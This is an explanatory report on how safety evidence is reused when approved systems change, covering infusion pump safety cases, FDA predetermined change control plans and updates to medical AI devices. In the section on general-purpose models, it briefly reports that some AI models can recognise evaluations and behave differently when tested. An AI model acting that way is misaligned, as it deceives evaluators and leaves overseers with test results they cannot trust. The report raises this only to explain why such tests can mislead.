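# Reusing safety evidence when an approved system changes: medical devices, avionics and general-purpose AI models

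## What safety evidence is and how a change can invalidate it

Many products, such as drug pumps, aircraft computers, railway signals and chemical plant control systems, need approval before use because a fault in them can kill. The approval rests on evidence about one version of the product, used in one way. When the maker later corrects a software fault, replaces a component that its supplier has stopped producing, or adds a function, somebody has to decide how much of the old evidence still counts. Regulated industries have written procedures for that decision. Developers of large AI models, who release new versions every few months, face the same decision with much less to guide them.

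Assurance evidence is the material that gives people grounds to believe a system is safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), counts facts, analyses, research conclusions, test data and expert opinions as evidence. Test reports prove little without an argument that explains what they show. Weinstock and Goodenough (2009), in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*, compare this with a trial, where a jury cannot tell what fingerprints have to do with the defendant unless someone explains the connection, and has every reason to doubt an argument made without evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

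### A small safety case

An infusion pump feeds a fluid, usually a drug, into a patient's bloodstream at a controlled rate. Weinstock and Goodenough wrote part of a safety case for an imaginary pump in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). GSN, which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, uses diagrams to link a safety case's claims to argument strategies, context, assumptions and evidence. Part of their case covers the battery, which lets patients walk to the bathroom while connected to the pump. If the battery runs out, the pump stops delivering the drug. An alarm therefore starts 10 to 15 minutes beforehand, which is early enough for a caregiver to reach the pump but late enough that the caregiver does not put off responding.

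In condensed form, and with an ordinary hospital ward filled in as the setting, the argument looks like this.

| Part of the case | GSN element and its shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal (rectangle) | The pump's design adequately mitigates the hazard of battery exhaustion |
| Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) | Take each way in which a caregiver could fail to get a timely warning, and deal with it |
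| Context | Context (rounded rectangle) | Use on a hospital ward, where a caregiver can reach the pump within ten minutes |
| Assumption | Assumption (oval marked A) | A caregiver who hears the alarm plugs the pump in |
| Evidence | Solution (circle) | Test results: the alarm starts 10 to 15 minutes before exhaustion, with new and well-used batteries and under different electrical loads |
| Evidence | Solution (circle) | Analysis of the algorithm that estimates remaining battery life |

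Weinstock and Goodenough's argument depends on an assumption about the caregiver that they do not record. The strategy splits the claim into three smaller goals: the alarm starts inside the 10-to-15-minute window, ten minutes is long enough on this ward, and people can hear the alarm over other equipment. Both pieces of evidence concern only the first goal. The other two would each have a hollow diamond, the GSN mark for a goal that nobody has yet argued for.

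The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), by SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, allows an author to assert a claim only in a specified context. Under the standard, a context or assumption attached to a goal applies to the entire argument beneath it. The standard also states that drawing an argument in the notation does not make it true.

### Changing an approved system

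Change control is the set of rules that decide who may change an approved system, what they must check first, and who must agree. For years, the core US rule for medical devices was a single sentence, quoted in the *Definitive Guide to Change Management for Medical Devices* from Greenlight Guru, a vendor of quality-management software. It required manufacturers to keep procedures for identifying, documenting, validating or verifying, reviewing and approving design changes "before their implementation". Since 2 February 2026, the requirements have come from the international standard ISO 13485:2016, which FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) incorporates by reference. The duty still covers changes made long after a design has gone into production, as it did under FDA's *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997).

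Change impact analysis identifies which parts of a system, and which claims and evidence about its safety, a proposed change could affect. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, this analysis covers which software modules a change affects and which earlier safety activities the developer must repeat. For *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016) interviewed 14 engineers at a company whose industrial control system dates from the 1980s and has over a million lines of code. Before committing a change, developers there answer twelve questions on a form, including which code files and modules they modified, which documents need revising and which test cases need running.

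These engineers had little trouble with the code itself, but they struggled with the associated requirements, specifications and tests, which a change affects only indirectly. One of them said of his own completed forms, "I cannot evaluate it. I am the judge." He was the only one of the fourteen interviewed to name trust in his own analyses as his main difficulty, and fourteen people at one firm are a small sample. Still, two or three of them found it hard to select the tests that a change required, even though the firm had a formal process and decades of practice.

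The owner of an approved system has three basic policies for handling change: freeze the system, reassess it in full after every change, or reuse whatever evidence still holds.

Freezing a product keeps the version in use identical to the version that passed the tests, but the conditions around it can still change. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid consider it almost inevitable that a safety case will need updating even if neither the system nor the regulations change, because the first version relies on predictions that are later tested by operating experience. Freezing also leaves faults uncorrected, and the pump problems reported most often to the FDA include software errors, battery failures and alarm failures.

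Full reassessment does not rely on old evidence, but it is expensive. Weinstock and Goodenough described the FDA's review of critical device software as "time consuming, complex, and potentially inconsistent", and a maker who must repeat the whole review for each correction will make fewer corrections. The FDA leans towards fresh review for infusion pumps and expects most modifications to require a new 510(k), a submission showing that a device is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market. Even a new 510(k) does not start from nothing, because it compares the device with an earlier product.

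Reusing safety evidence can save work when a system changes. Weinstock and Goodenough argue that if a maker changes the pump, only the affected portions of the safety case should need another review. They present this as a likely benefit but had no measurements of it. Kelly and McDermid also think the right response lies somewhere between leaving the safety case alone and rewriting it, and they want the owner to state and justify the choice each time. Regulators and engineers have since built on the idea with the predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA authorises certain later changes in advance, and with safety cases made of separable argument modules. These approaches all depend on a correct impact analysis, and Borg and colleagues note that inadequate analyses have contributed to past accidents and near-accidents.

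### Four ways a change invalidates evidence

Suppose the pump's maker fits a brighter display but keeps the same battery and alarm software. The engineer recording the change may well write that it concerns only the screen. But a brighter display draws more current, which affects how long the battery lasts, so the battery test report is now accurate only for the old version of the pump. Jaradat and Graydon give a software example in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*. Engineers simplify the design of a fuel-monitoring system for heavy vehicles, moving it from version 1.0 to 1.1, but the analysis showing that the software cannot get stuck still refers to 1.0. Version labels would reveal the mismatch if someone had recorded what went into each piece of evidence. Engineers could then rerun the analysis or test, which is straightforward but tedious.

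Rerunning the test does not help when an assumption becomes false. Suppose a software update adds warnings for several minor conditions, so the pump beeps many times in a shift and nurses learn to silence it without looking. The battery alarm still starts 10 to 15 minutes before the battery runs out and would pass every timing test, but the caregiver who hears it no longer plugs the pump in. Kelly and McDermid describe the same problem in train cabs, where a driver who hears a warning buzzer more often than necessary may come to cancel it by instinct and carry on. The FDA's list of pump hazards includes nuisance alarms that users ignore. In GSN, an assumption applies to everything below the goal it belongs to, so losing this one undermines the whole battery argument, including the parts supported by sound test results.

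The use or setting can change while the product stays the same. Ten minutes' warning was judged enough to mitigate the hazard on a hospital ward. If the maker sells the identical pump for use at home, the person who must respond may be the patient, who is asleep, or a relative who is out. The timing evidence still shows when the alarm starts, but it no longer shows that the alarm protects anyone, because that conclusion depended on the ward setting. The FDA clears a device for an intended use, meaning the purpose, users and conditions for which it authorises the device. Its pump guidance warns that changing the intended use may make a device ineligible for the 510(k) route and subject to a more demanding approval process.

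The hardest case to notice is a test that no longer measures what it used to. Weinstock and Goodenough require well-used batteries in the timing test because older batteries lose power faster. Suppose the laboratory produces "well-used" batteries by charging and discharging new ones three hundred times. The maker then switches to a type of cell that wears out mainly through heat and age, and hardly at all through charging. The laboratory follows its protocol on the current version of the pump, in the right setting, and the alarm passes. But the tested cells are still as good as new, so the test reveals little about a pump that has spent three years in a warm storeroom. The new result is weaker evidence than the old one, and nothing in the report shows this.

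### How developers build and change a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model is an AI model, such as a large language model, that can do many different tasks and that companies build into many products. A very large collection of numbers, called its parameters, determines how it responds to any input. Training sets these numbers, without an engineer choosing any of them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for a typical system with a trillion parameters.

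Initial training, or pre-training, runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, this takes 10^26 arithmetic operations. Post-training is everything after that run, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of output that score well. It shapes the model's behaviour and skills, including what it refuses to do. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an article on an international scientific assessment, notes that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training. A developer can therefore produce a considerably different model without repeating the expensive first run.

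During training, developers save checkpoints, each a record of the model's parameters at that point. Testers examine one checkpoint. If training continues after they finish, customers receive a later version, and the test report, like the one for the pump with the dimmer display, doesn't cover the version in use.

Developers can also change the parts of the system around the model without changing the model's parameters. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions ahead of whatever the user types. Tools let it search the web, run programs or work on files. Outer safeguards screen inputs and outputs and watch for misuse. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of any one does less harm. But a safety argument that relies on a filter depends on how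 well that filter performs, so replacing the filter can invalidate the argument. Adding a tool changes how the model is used. A test of whether a model can explain a computer attack is little evidence of what the model will do once it can run the code.

General-purpose AI has a counterpart to the misleading battery test. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the same assessment that Heise covered, reports that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. If a new version is better at this than its predecessor, the two may get the same score on the same test because the old model behaved well and the new one recognised that it was being tested.

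The system prompt, the tools and many of the filters are ordinary text and software, so developers can at least apply ordinary impact analysis to them. Retraining is harder to analyze this way. The control-system engineers' form required a list of the changed files and modules, but for a retrained model that list would contain one file of parameters, potentially altered throughout, and no developer can reliably trace particular safety claims to particular parameters. Buhl and colleagues try to allow for change in their sketch by including a margin. The safety case covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, plus some further training, and the developer must prepare a new case once the system exceeds that margin. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

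Some reuse of old assessment results is hard to avoid when AI models are replaced quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, published results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the model's release date, 24 July 2026. Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 sixty days later, on 22 September. A two-month assessment of Opus 5 that began on its release date would have finished at about the time Opus 5.5 launched. Companies competing at this pace will not freeze their models, and a full reassessment of each new model would have to fit into a few weeks.

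To decide when old evidence still applies to a new version, a pump maker can try to trace the change through parts, documents and tests whose connections people designed and recorded. The developer of a retrained model has no such record for the parameters and has to find another reason to believe that earlier results still apply.

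## The FDA's predetermined change control plan

Before changing a medical device already on the US market, its maker must decide whether the change needs a new submission to the FDA. For devices cleared through a 510(k), 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) requires a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, such as a significant change in design, material, energy source or manufacturing process, and for a major change in intended use (quoted in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2024). The rule is broader for devices that went through premarket approval (PMA), the FDA's most demanding route. Under 21 CFR 814.39(a), their makers must, with some exceptions, file a PMA supplement for any change affecting safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is not significant. Makers document smaller changes in their own records,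 and PMA holders also list them in periodic reports to the FDA.

The 510(k) rule depends on what a change *could* do, and it has no exception for improvements. That is tolerable for a pump whose maker redesigns the battery every few years, but it is a heavier burden on machine-learning software. Suppose a company trained an alarm model on records from twelve hospitals and now has records from thirty. Retraining will probably make the model better, but it may also change how many emergencies the model catches and how often it raises a false alarm. Each retraining is therefore likely to need its own submission, and a company that wants to retrain every year may decide that the improvement isn't worth the paperwork. Yet the FDA counts learning from real-world data among the greatest potential benefits of machine-learning devices.

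In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), submitted with the original application, a device's maker describes later changes and the tests each must pass. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then carry out the changes without returning for permission. In a webinar, *Draft Guidance* (2024), FDA staff pointed to similar older policies. For example, a maker can generally change a device's expiry date without a new 510(k) if it supports the new date with the test methods described in the 510(k) the FDA already cleared.

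### From discussion paper to guidance

The FDA first proposed the plan in an April 2019 discussion paper on software that uses machine learning. That version had two parts. The "pre-specifications" were the changes the maker expected to make, and the "algorithm change protocol" was its method for controlling the risks of those changes.

Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Code, *§ 360e–4*). Under this section, a maker needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The section applies to every kind of device, with or without software. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, which appears to rule out authorising an inadequate device on the promise of a later repair. A 510(k) device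 must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate, the earlier product its maker compared it with. The FDA may attach conditions to a plan, including performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

The FDA then issued guidance for AI devices, first as a draft in April 2023 and then in a final version dated 4 December 2024. The draft divided the plan into its present three parts. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found the final text close to the draft on both the required parts and the kinds of change a plan may include. She thought the most noteworthy difference was the title, which now covers AI in general and not only machine learning. Al-Faruque (2024), in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*, reported several added sections, including one on version control. The guidance consists of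 recommendations, and a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

The FDA issued the current version in August 2025. National Law Review dates it to 18 August and describes it as the final guidance that followed an "initial" one, but the December 2024 version was already final. The FDA's web page for the August version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), gives the same docket number, three-part plan and routes to authorisation as the December version, and does not list any changes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, which the December version also included. These similarities suggest a light revision, though the detailed wording may differ.

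The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, has finalised a technical document on how other agencies may adopt predetermined change control plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027 include final guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life and a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

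### What goes into a plan

Under the December 2024 guidance, the first part of a plan is the Description of Modifications. It lists each planned change, the reason for it, and the characteristics and performance that the device should have afterwards. The FDA expects three broad types:

- better measured performance, usually from retraining on new data of the same kind
- new sources of input or new compatible equipment, such as another manufacturer's scanner
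- some changes in use, such as tailoring the device to a group of patients already within its authorised population, once enough data on them exist.

Every change must stay within the device's intended use. In general it should also stay within the "indications for use", which state more narrowly the conditions and patients the device is for. The FDA considers most changes to the indications hard to judge in advance, because it would have to decide whether a device will be safe for a purpose nobody has yet tested.

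The maker also states whether each update will be manual, with a person taking part in the work or the decision, or automatic, with software making the change by itself (often called continuous learning). The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go. An update may go to every device on the market or differ from hospital to hospital. If it differs, the maker must explain which local conditions justify the difference.

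The second part, the Modification Protocol, sets the methods and acceptance criteria for developing, testing and releasing each change. One of its goals is for the maker to still generate, and keep on file, the information it would otherwise have sent to the FDA. A PCCP therefore removes the need for a new submission but leaves much of the testing in place. The maker reuses the FDA's earlier judgement that a test is good enough, but has to run that test again on the changed device.

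The protocol has four components. Data management covers how the maker will collect and label new data and keep the test data away from the developers. Test data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. The FDA asks how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that the results reflect current patients and current care. This partly addresses the problem of the artificially aged pump batteries. The FDA also asks about using the same test data many times. Developers who see the score after every update gradually learn what raises it, even if they never open the files.

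Re-training practices specify which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or signs that incoming data have drifted from the old. If developers plan to alter the model's architecture, for example by adding layers to a neural network, they must justify each alteration. If they retrain only some parts of the software, they also need a plan to ensure that the other functions are unaffected.

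Performance evaluation sets the study design, measurements, statistical tests and pass marks. The maker compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original guards against bio-creep, the loss of performance that can build up when each update need only be almost as good as the one before. The tests must also cover specifications that the maker may have affected unintentionally. If the maker cannot resolve a failure, it records the result and does not release the update. It may test again if a root cause analysis shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable if, for example, a cable was loose, but the maker performs the analysis itself and has an interest in finding a cause that permits a retest.

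Update procedures cover everything after a successful test: installing the new version, revising the label, telling users what changed and monitoring for harm. The FDA asks makers, among other things, whether they can return devices to an earlier version if an update causes problems.

The third part of the plan is the Impact Assessment. For each change, the maker compares a device with only that change to a device with no changes, and sets out the benefits and risks. The maker also explains how the changes affect one another and describes the combined effect of all of them. If each change can be adopted independently, three changes allow eight versions of the device, counting the original, and ten allow 1,024.

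The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can verify and validate. Staff at the FDA webinar warned against listing every change a company might want to make, because reviewers may be unable to reach a decision on a plan that covers too many aspects of a device. Reviewers have to find the device safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to its predicate, with each planned change included. If their objections to the plan remain unresolved, the maker can withdraw it and still receive authorisation for the device alone.

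A traceability table lists which methods in the protocol apply to each planned change. In this sample from the FDA, each letter stands for a method described elsewhere in the plan.

| Planned change | Data management | Re-training | Performance evaluation | Update procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modification 1 | Method A | Method D | Method G | Method J |
| Modification 2 | Method A | Method E | Method H | Method J |
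| Modification 3 | Method B | Method F | Method I | Method J |

If the maker finds a flaw in Method A, the table shows that it affects Modifications 1 and 2 but not Modification 3. The maker selects its tests before authorisation, when a reviewer can check the choice, whereas the engineers Borg and colleagues interviewed selected theirs after making the change. The maker can select tests this early only because it has named the changes in advance.

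### A patient monitor from plan to release

The guidance ends with six hypothetical devices. One is software for intensive care that reads signals such as heart activity, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor. The software sounds an alarm when its AI model detects a pattern that occurs at the onset of physiologic instability.

The maker plans to reduce false alarms by retraining the model on more data. The updated software must meet two criteria. The false alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity, the share of real episodes that the software catches, must stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's sensitivity. A non-inferiority margin is the largest loss of performance, relative to a chosen comparator, allowed in a test.

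The FDA's example uses letters in place of figures, but a real plan should state the figures wherever possible. If the original device detects 90% of episodes and the margin is three percentage points, the retrained model has to show a sensitivity above 87%.

After authorisation, the maker collects recordings as the protocol prescribes. Clinicians mark when each episode began without seeing the model's output. Recordings from hospitals that contributed no training data go into a locked test set, and the developers retrain the model on the rest. In the test, the retrained model detects 895 of 1,000 episodes (89.5%).

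That is half a point below the original, and the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower by chance. The usual 95% confidence interval extends down to about 87.6%, which is still above 87%, so the model passes. If the test set had only 200 episodes, a model that caught 179 would also score 89.5%, but the interval would extend down to about 85.3% and the maker could not release the update under its plan. The protocol therefore has to explain how the maker will choose the sample size.

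False alarms have fallen significantly too. The maker puts the new performance figures on the label, tells the hospitals, documents the change in its quality system and releases the software. It does not send the FDA a new submission. Its monitoring plan should then detect any rise in adverse events under the new version.

The guidance continues its example with a retraining that has an unexpected result. The new model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but the maker notices that it can now predict instability before it begins, which the old model could not do. The maker would like to advertise this, but needs a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing predictions of a future state and the claim would change the indications for use. The planned tests could not have measured how good the predictions were, because the people who wrote the protocol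 did not know the model would make any.

### Changes outside the plan

The other examples follow the same pattern, with one change that the maker may release and at least one that it may not.

| Device | Change the maker can release under its plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitoring software | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside the margin | Claiming to predict instability before its onset |
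| Skin lesion software for primary care | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications | Use with a thermal camera; a version for patients themselves |
| Ventilator settings software | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder, at the sites concerned | The same kind of retraining, judged against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
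| Ultrasound assistant for the shoulder | Significantly better sensitivity and specificity | Claiming better performance in a subset of children |
| Feeding tube X-ray software | Higher sensitivity; use with more X-ray machines | Also detecting a pneumothorax, or air around the lung |
| Cancer imaging system sold with an imaging drug | Image processing that is 20% faster and equally accurate | Use in a new patient population; a modified dose of the drug |

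Some of the exclusions are stricter than one might expect. The ultrasound assistant is already authorised for children, but its maker has to file a new submission to claim that it now works better for some of them, because the plan did not include that claim. The new X-ray function is also excluded, even though it has the same sensitivity and specificity as the old one and was trained on the same database. Missing a collapsed lung has different consequences from missing a badly placed tube, and the authorised plan contains no assessment of those consequences.

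The skin lesion software is authorised for use by primary care providers, who can weigh its analysis against a physical examination. A patient using it at home would have only the analysis and the advice to see a dermatologist. As with the pump that moved from the ward to the home, evidence from one setting cannot replace evidence from the other.

A plan covers a change if its Description of Modifications includes the change and the developers followed its Modification Protocol in making it. The maker decides for itself whether a change meets both conditions. If it does, the maker documents the change and releases it. If not, the ordinary rules apply and will probably require a submission, since a plan contains only changes big enough to have needed one without the plan.

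The ventilator software does not meet the protocol. Its maker did the planned retraining for the planned patients but had to use a different reference standard, the method for establishing each patient's true condition. The FDA calls this a deviation, as it does any case where a maker does not or cannot follow its plan. Changing the reference standard changes what a good score means, so the original justification for the pass mark the FDA agreed to no longer holds.

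The guidance is optional, but a company that uses an authorised plan has to keep to it. Deviating from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. Leaving a planned change undone, or filing an ordinary submission for it instead, does not count as a deviation.

Because the company does so much of the checking itself, the FDA also considers how well the company runs its quality system. The FDA must refuse a plan in a PMA application if it finds that the device's manufacturing methods or facilities break the quality rules. It can withhold 510(k) clearance only if such a failure is substantially likely to pose a serious risk to health.

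A maker may want to amend its plan to use a better test or add a change that it did not foresee. The FDA expects that amending a plan will generally require a new submission, because a new test or pass mark can affect safety as much as a new model can. Otherwise, a maker whose update failed a test could rewrite the test without review. Reviewers concentrate on what is different, and the FDA asks for a summary of the amendments and, where practicable, a copy with the edits marked. For a 510(k) device, a shorter "special 510(k)" may be enough if well-established methods exist for evaluating the amendment.

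### Which version a later device is compared with

When a product has changed under a plan, only the version cleared or approved "prior to changes made under the predetermined change control plan" may serve as a predicate, the version used for comparison in a later 510(k) (section 515C(c), as worded in the U.S. Code).

Suppose the FDA clears a company's skin lesion software when it recognises 85% of melanomas, and updates under the plan later raise the figure to 91%. If a competitor then claims that its own product is equivalent, the FDA must compare that product with the 85% version, which is the one its reviewers examined. This prevents a chain of equivalence claims from resting on versions that only their maker has tested. It also means that the competitor's product may be cleared even if it is worse than the version doctors can already buy. If an update had made the original worse in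 some respect, the competitor could not use the updated version to justify the same weakness.

If the maker later files another 510(k), perhaps for a change outside the plan, and the FDA clears it, the device, including its earlier updates, can then serve as a predicate. For that review, the FDA wants a summary of the updates and a description of the device's current performance, but it does not intend to reassess whether each update was adequate. The later clearance therefore still relies partly on the originally agreed test methods, and a weakness in those methods could carry over into the standard that competitors have to meet.

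### Plans for other devices

Section 515C does not limit plans to AI devices, and in August 2024 the FDA published a draft guidance for medical devices in general, with the same three parts. Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* gives examples that include changes to sterilization, packaging and raw materials, and certain software updates. Staff at the FDA webinar said that a maker should have only one authorised version of its plan at a time. They also thought that users might not need to know about a plan that covers only manufacturing changes, but that the label of an AI device should state that the device has a plan.

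FDA has been slow to finalise the draft. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* put the document among the final guidances on the "A-list", the priority documents that the agency's device centre intended to publish that year. The year ended on 30 September 2026, but FDA's page *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) still carries the labels "Draft" and "Not for implementation". Taylor reports that the fiscal 2027 priorities include one final guidance held over from the previous year, which may or may not be this one. The agency is still adding to its material on the subject, as *CDRH New*, the device centre's news page, has entries dated 20 October 2026 on change control plans and on novel devices that have them. Makers of other devices do not have to wait for the final text. FDA staff told the webinar that section 515C was already in effect and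 that the agency could authorise such plans at once.

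## How medical AI devices have been updated in practice

The FDA designed its plans largely with retraining in mind, but makers of AI devices seldom reported retraining them before the plans were available. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) searched the FDA's authorisation documents for what makers had changed. They started with the agency's list of 521 AI authorisations up to October 2022 and added 46 later ones, up to July 2023, that named a listed device as their predicate. Company and product names vary between documents, so the team had to work out which authorisations belonged to the same product. They counted an authorisation as an update if the new device and its predicate were both AI devices with the same manufacturer and FDA product code.

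The 567 authorisations covered 416 different devices. Makers had updated 101 of these at least once, but reported retraining the model on new data for only six. The table below lists the changes described in the documents for the other 95, and some devices appear in more than one row.

| Reported change | Devices |
|---|---|
| A new or additional task, such as finding fractures in ankles as well as wrists | 55 |
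| Software or hardware changes unrelated to the model or its use | 37 |
| A change to the model that the maker did not specify | 22 |
| A new kind of input, such as 3D mammograms | 21 |
| A different model design | 13 |
| A different group of patients, such as children | 5 |

The median update came 17 months after the previous authorisation. Allowing for devices too new to have been updated yet, Wu and colleagues estimate that about 35% of devices receive some kind of update within seven years, and that 1.7% receive a reported retraining. The makers of the six retrained devices gave few details. One wrote only that it had retrained the algorithm "on a larger database", and makers gave some indication of the quantity of data for only three of the devices.

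These documents show only the changes for which a maker filed a submission, so they miss any retraining whose effect the maker judged too small to need one. Some of the 22 unspecified changes may also have been retrainings. The true number of retrainings could therefore be higher than the six that makers reported publicly.

Wu and colleagues suspect that makers have a stronger commercial reason to add features than to improve the model they already sell. They also list the costs of retraining, including new data, expert labels, computing and regulatory review. Regulatory review can't be the whole explanation, because the makers of the other 95 devices went through it for different changes. A PCCP wouldn't reduce the other costs.

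### Devices with an authorised plan

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (2026), Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 they found, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). The first dates from the third quarter of 2023. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity". They found the process generally accessible to makers with differing levels of experience, and conclude that something they have not identified is holding companies back.

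Other counts differ. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025. That leaves at most 12 for 2024. But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 15 radiology devices with plans in 2024, out of 28 devices with plans across all specialties. Those 28 and the 22 radiology devices from 2025 total 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found for three full years.

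Both studies found plans for only a small minority of devices, but the 2024 study's figure of 16.7% is about three times that of Dabek and colleagues. The samples probably differ, since the 2024 study covers 168 devices, which is low for one year if the FDA authorised 794 in three years. The official records are also inconsistent. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the preprint's reviewers had to resolve conflicts between the FDA's public database and the device's own summary.

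The preprint also reports 170 devices with plans across all FDA specialties. If that total and the count by Dabek and colleagues are both roughly right, most devices with plans aren't on the FDA's AI list.

Most of the planned changes in the radiology preprint involve retraining the algorithm, making the device compatible with more equipment or optimising the algorithm. There appears to be no comparable breakdown for AI devices across all specialties.

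Only part of each plan is public. In the study of 43 devices by Dabek and colleagues, public information included a list of modifications for 90% of devices, mention of a modification protocol for 83% and mention of an impact assessment for 72%. For about three quarters, it also mentioned a plan for notifying users, usually through the label or instructions for use. Only 30% of those notification plans included writing to users directly, so some hospitals may have to read a revised manual to learn that the software has changed.

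A public document can mention a protocol without giving its acceptance criteria. The radiology preprint scored the public documentation on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance, and the scores ranged from 0 to 8 with a mean of 5. The public summaries did not describe continuous performance monitoring or say how much drift in the data would trigger retraining. The FDA may have these details in the full plan, but a hospital can't use them to judge whether its software is due for an update. A gradual loss of accuracy may not appear in the FDA's adverse event database either, because it is not a reportable event, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after release.

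The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the same statistical targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets. The maker also had to show that performance in subgroups was non-inferior to that of the prior version. The fixed targets guard against a gradual decline in overall performance over successive updates (bio-creep), but the subgroups have less protection if the maker compares each later update only with the one before it.

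The counts above are of plans, and a maker may hold a plan for years without using it. No public count of updates released under plans appears to exist. Researchers can't compile one the way Wu and colleagues did, because makers don't file new submissions for these updates.

### Changes that nobody can specify in advance

Critics object that a plan covers only what the maker could foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* discusses a proposal to add such plans to the EU's medical device law, and says that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate their changes when they apply. The FDA's patient monitoring example shows this difficulty, since the retrained model acquired an unplanned ability to predict instability.

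But the restriction is useful, because reviewers cannot check whether a test suits an unnamed change. A maker with a new idea loses time by going back to the FDA, but the devices already on the market stay as the FDA authorised them. The objection to the restriction is stronger for software that learns continuously, because the data for each update do not exist when the maker writes the plan. The plan can specify how the software learns and what score it must reach, but it cannot describe the resulting model.

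So far, the argument over AI devices that keep learning in use is mostly about future products. The FDA said in a November 2024 briefing, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, that it had not yet authorised any of these "unlocked" devices. *AEGIS* counts more than 1,500 authorised machine-learning devices by June 2026 and still describes those on the market as generally locked.

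Even when a retraining is fully specified, its result can be hard to judge. In *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) criticise both the FDA's guidance and the EU's AI Act for not making clear what counts as better or worse performance. For example, an update might find more tumours in women under 50 but fewer in women over 70, which could raise the device's average score while making it more dangerous for the older group. González and colleagues want makers to settle such cases before approval by choosing the measurements, weighting them and stating what happens if an update helps some patients but harms others. The FDA's Modification Protocol can include such rules, but the maker has to propose them.

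### Different versions at different hospitals

If a device adapts to each hospital, products with the same name may perform differently, and test results from one site may no longer apply at another. Wu and colleagues tested how large this effect could be. They trained each model to recognise a pneumothorax on chest X-rays from one of three US hospitals: Stanford Health Care, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 X-rays from another of the three and tested it on X-rays from both hospitals.

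They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| First trained at | Then retrained at | AUC at the new hospital, before and after | AUC at the first hospital, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
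| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
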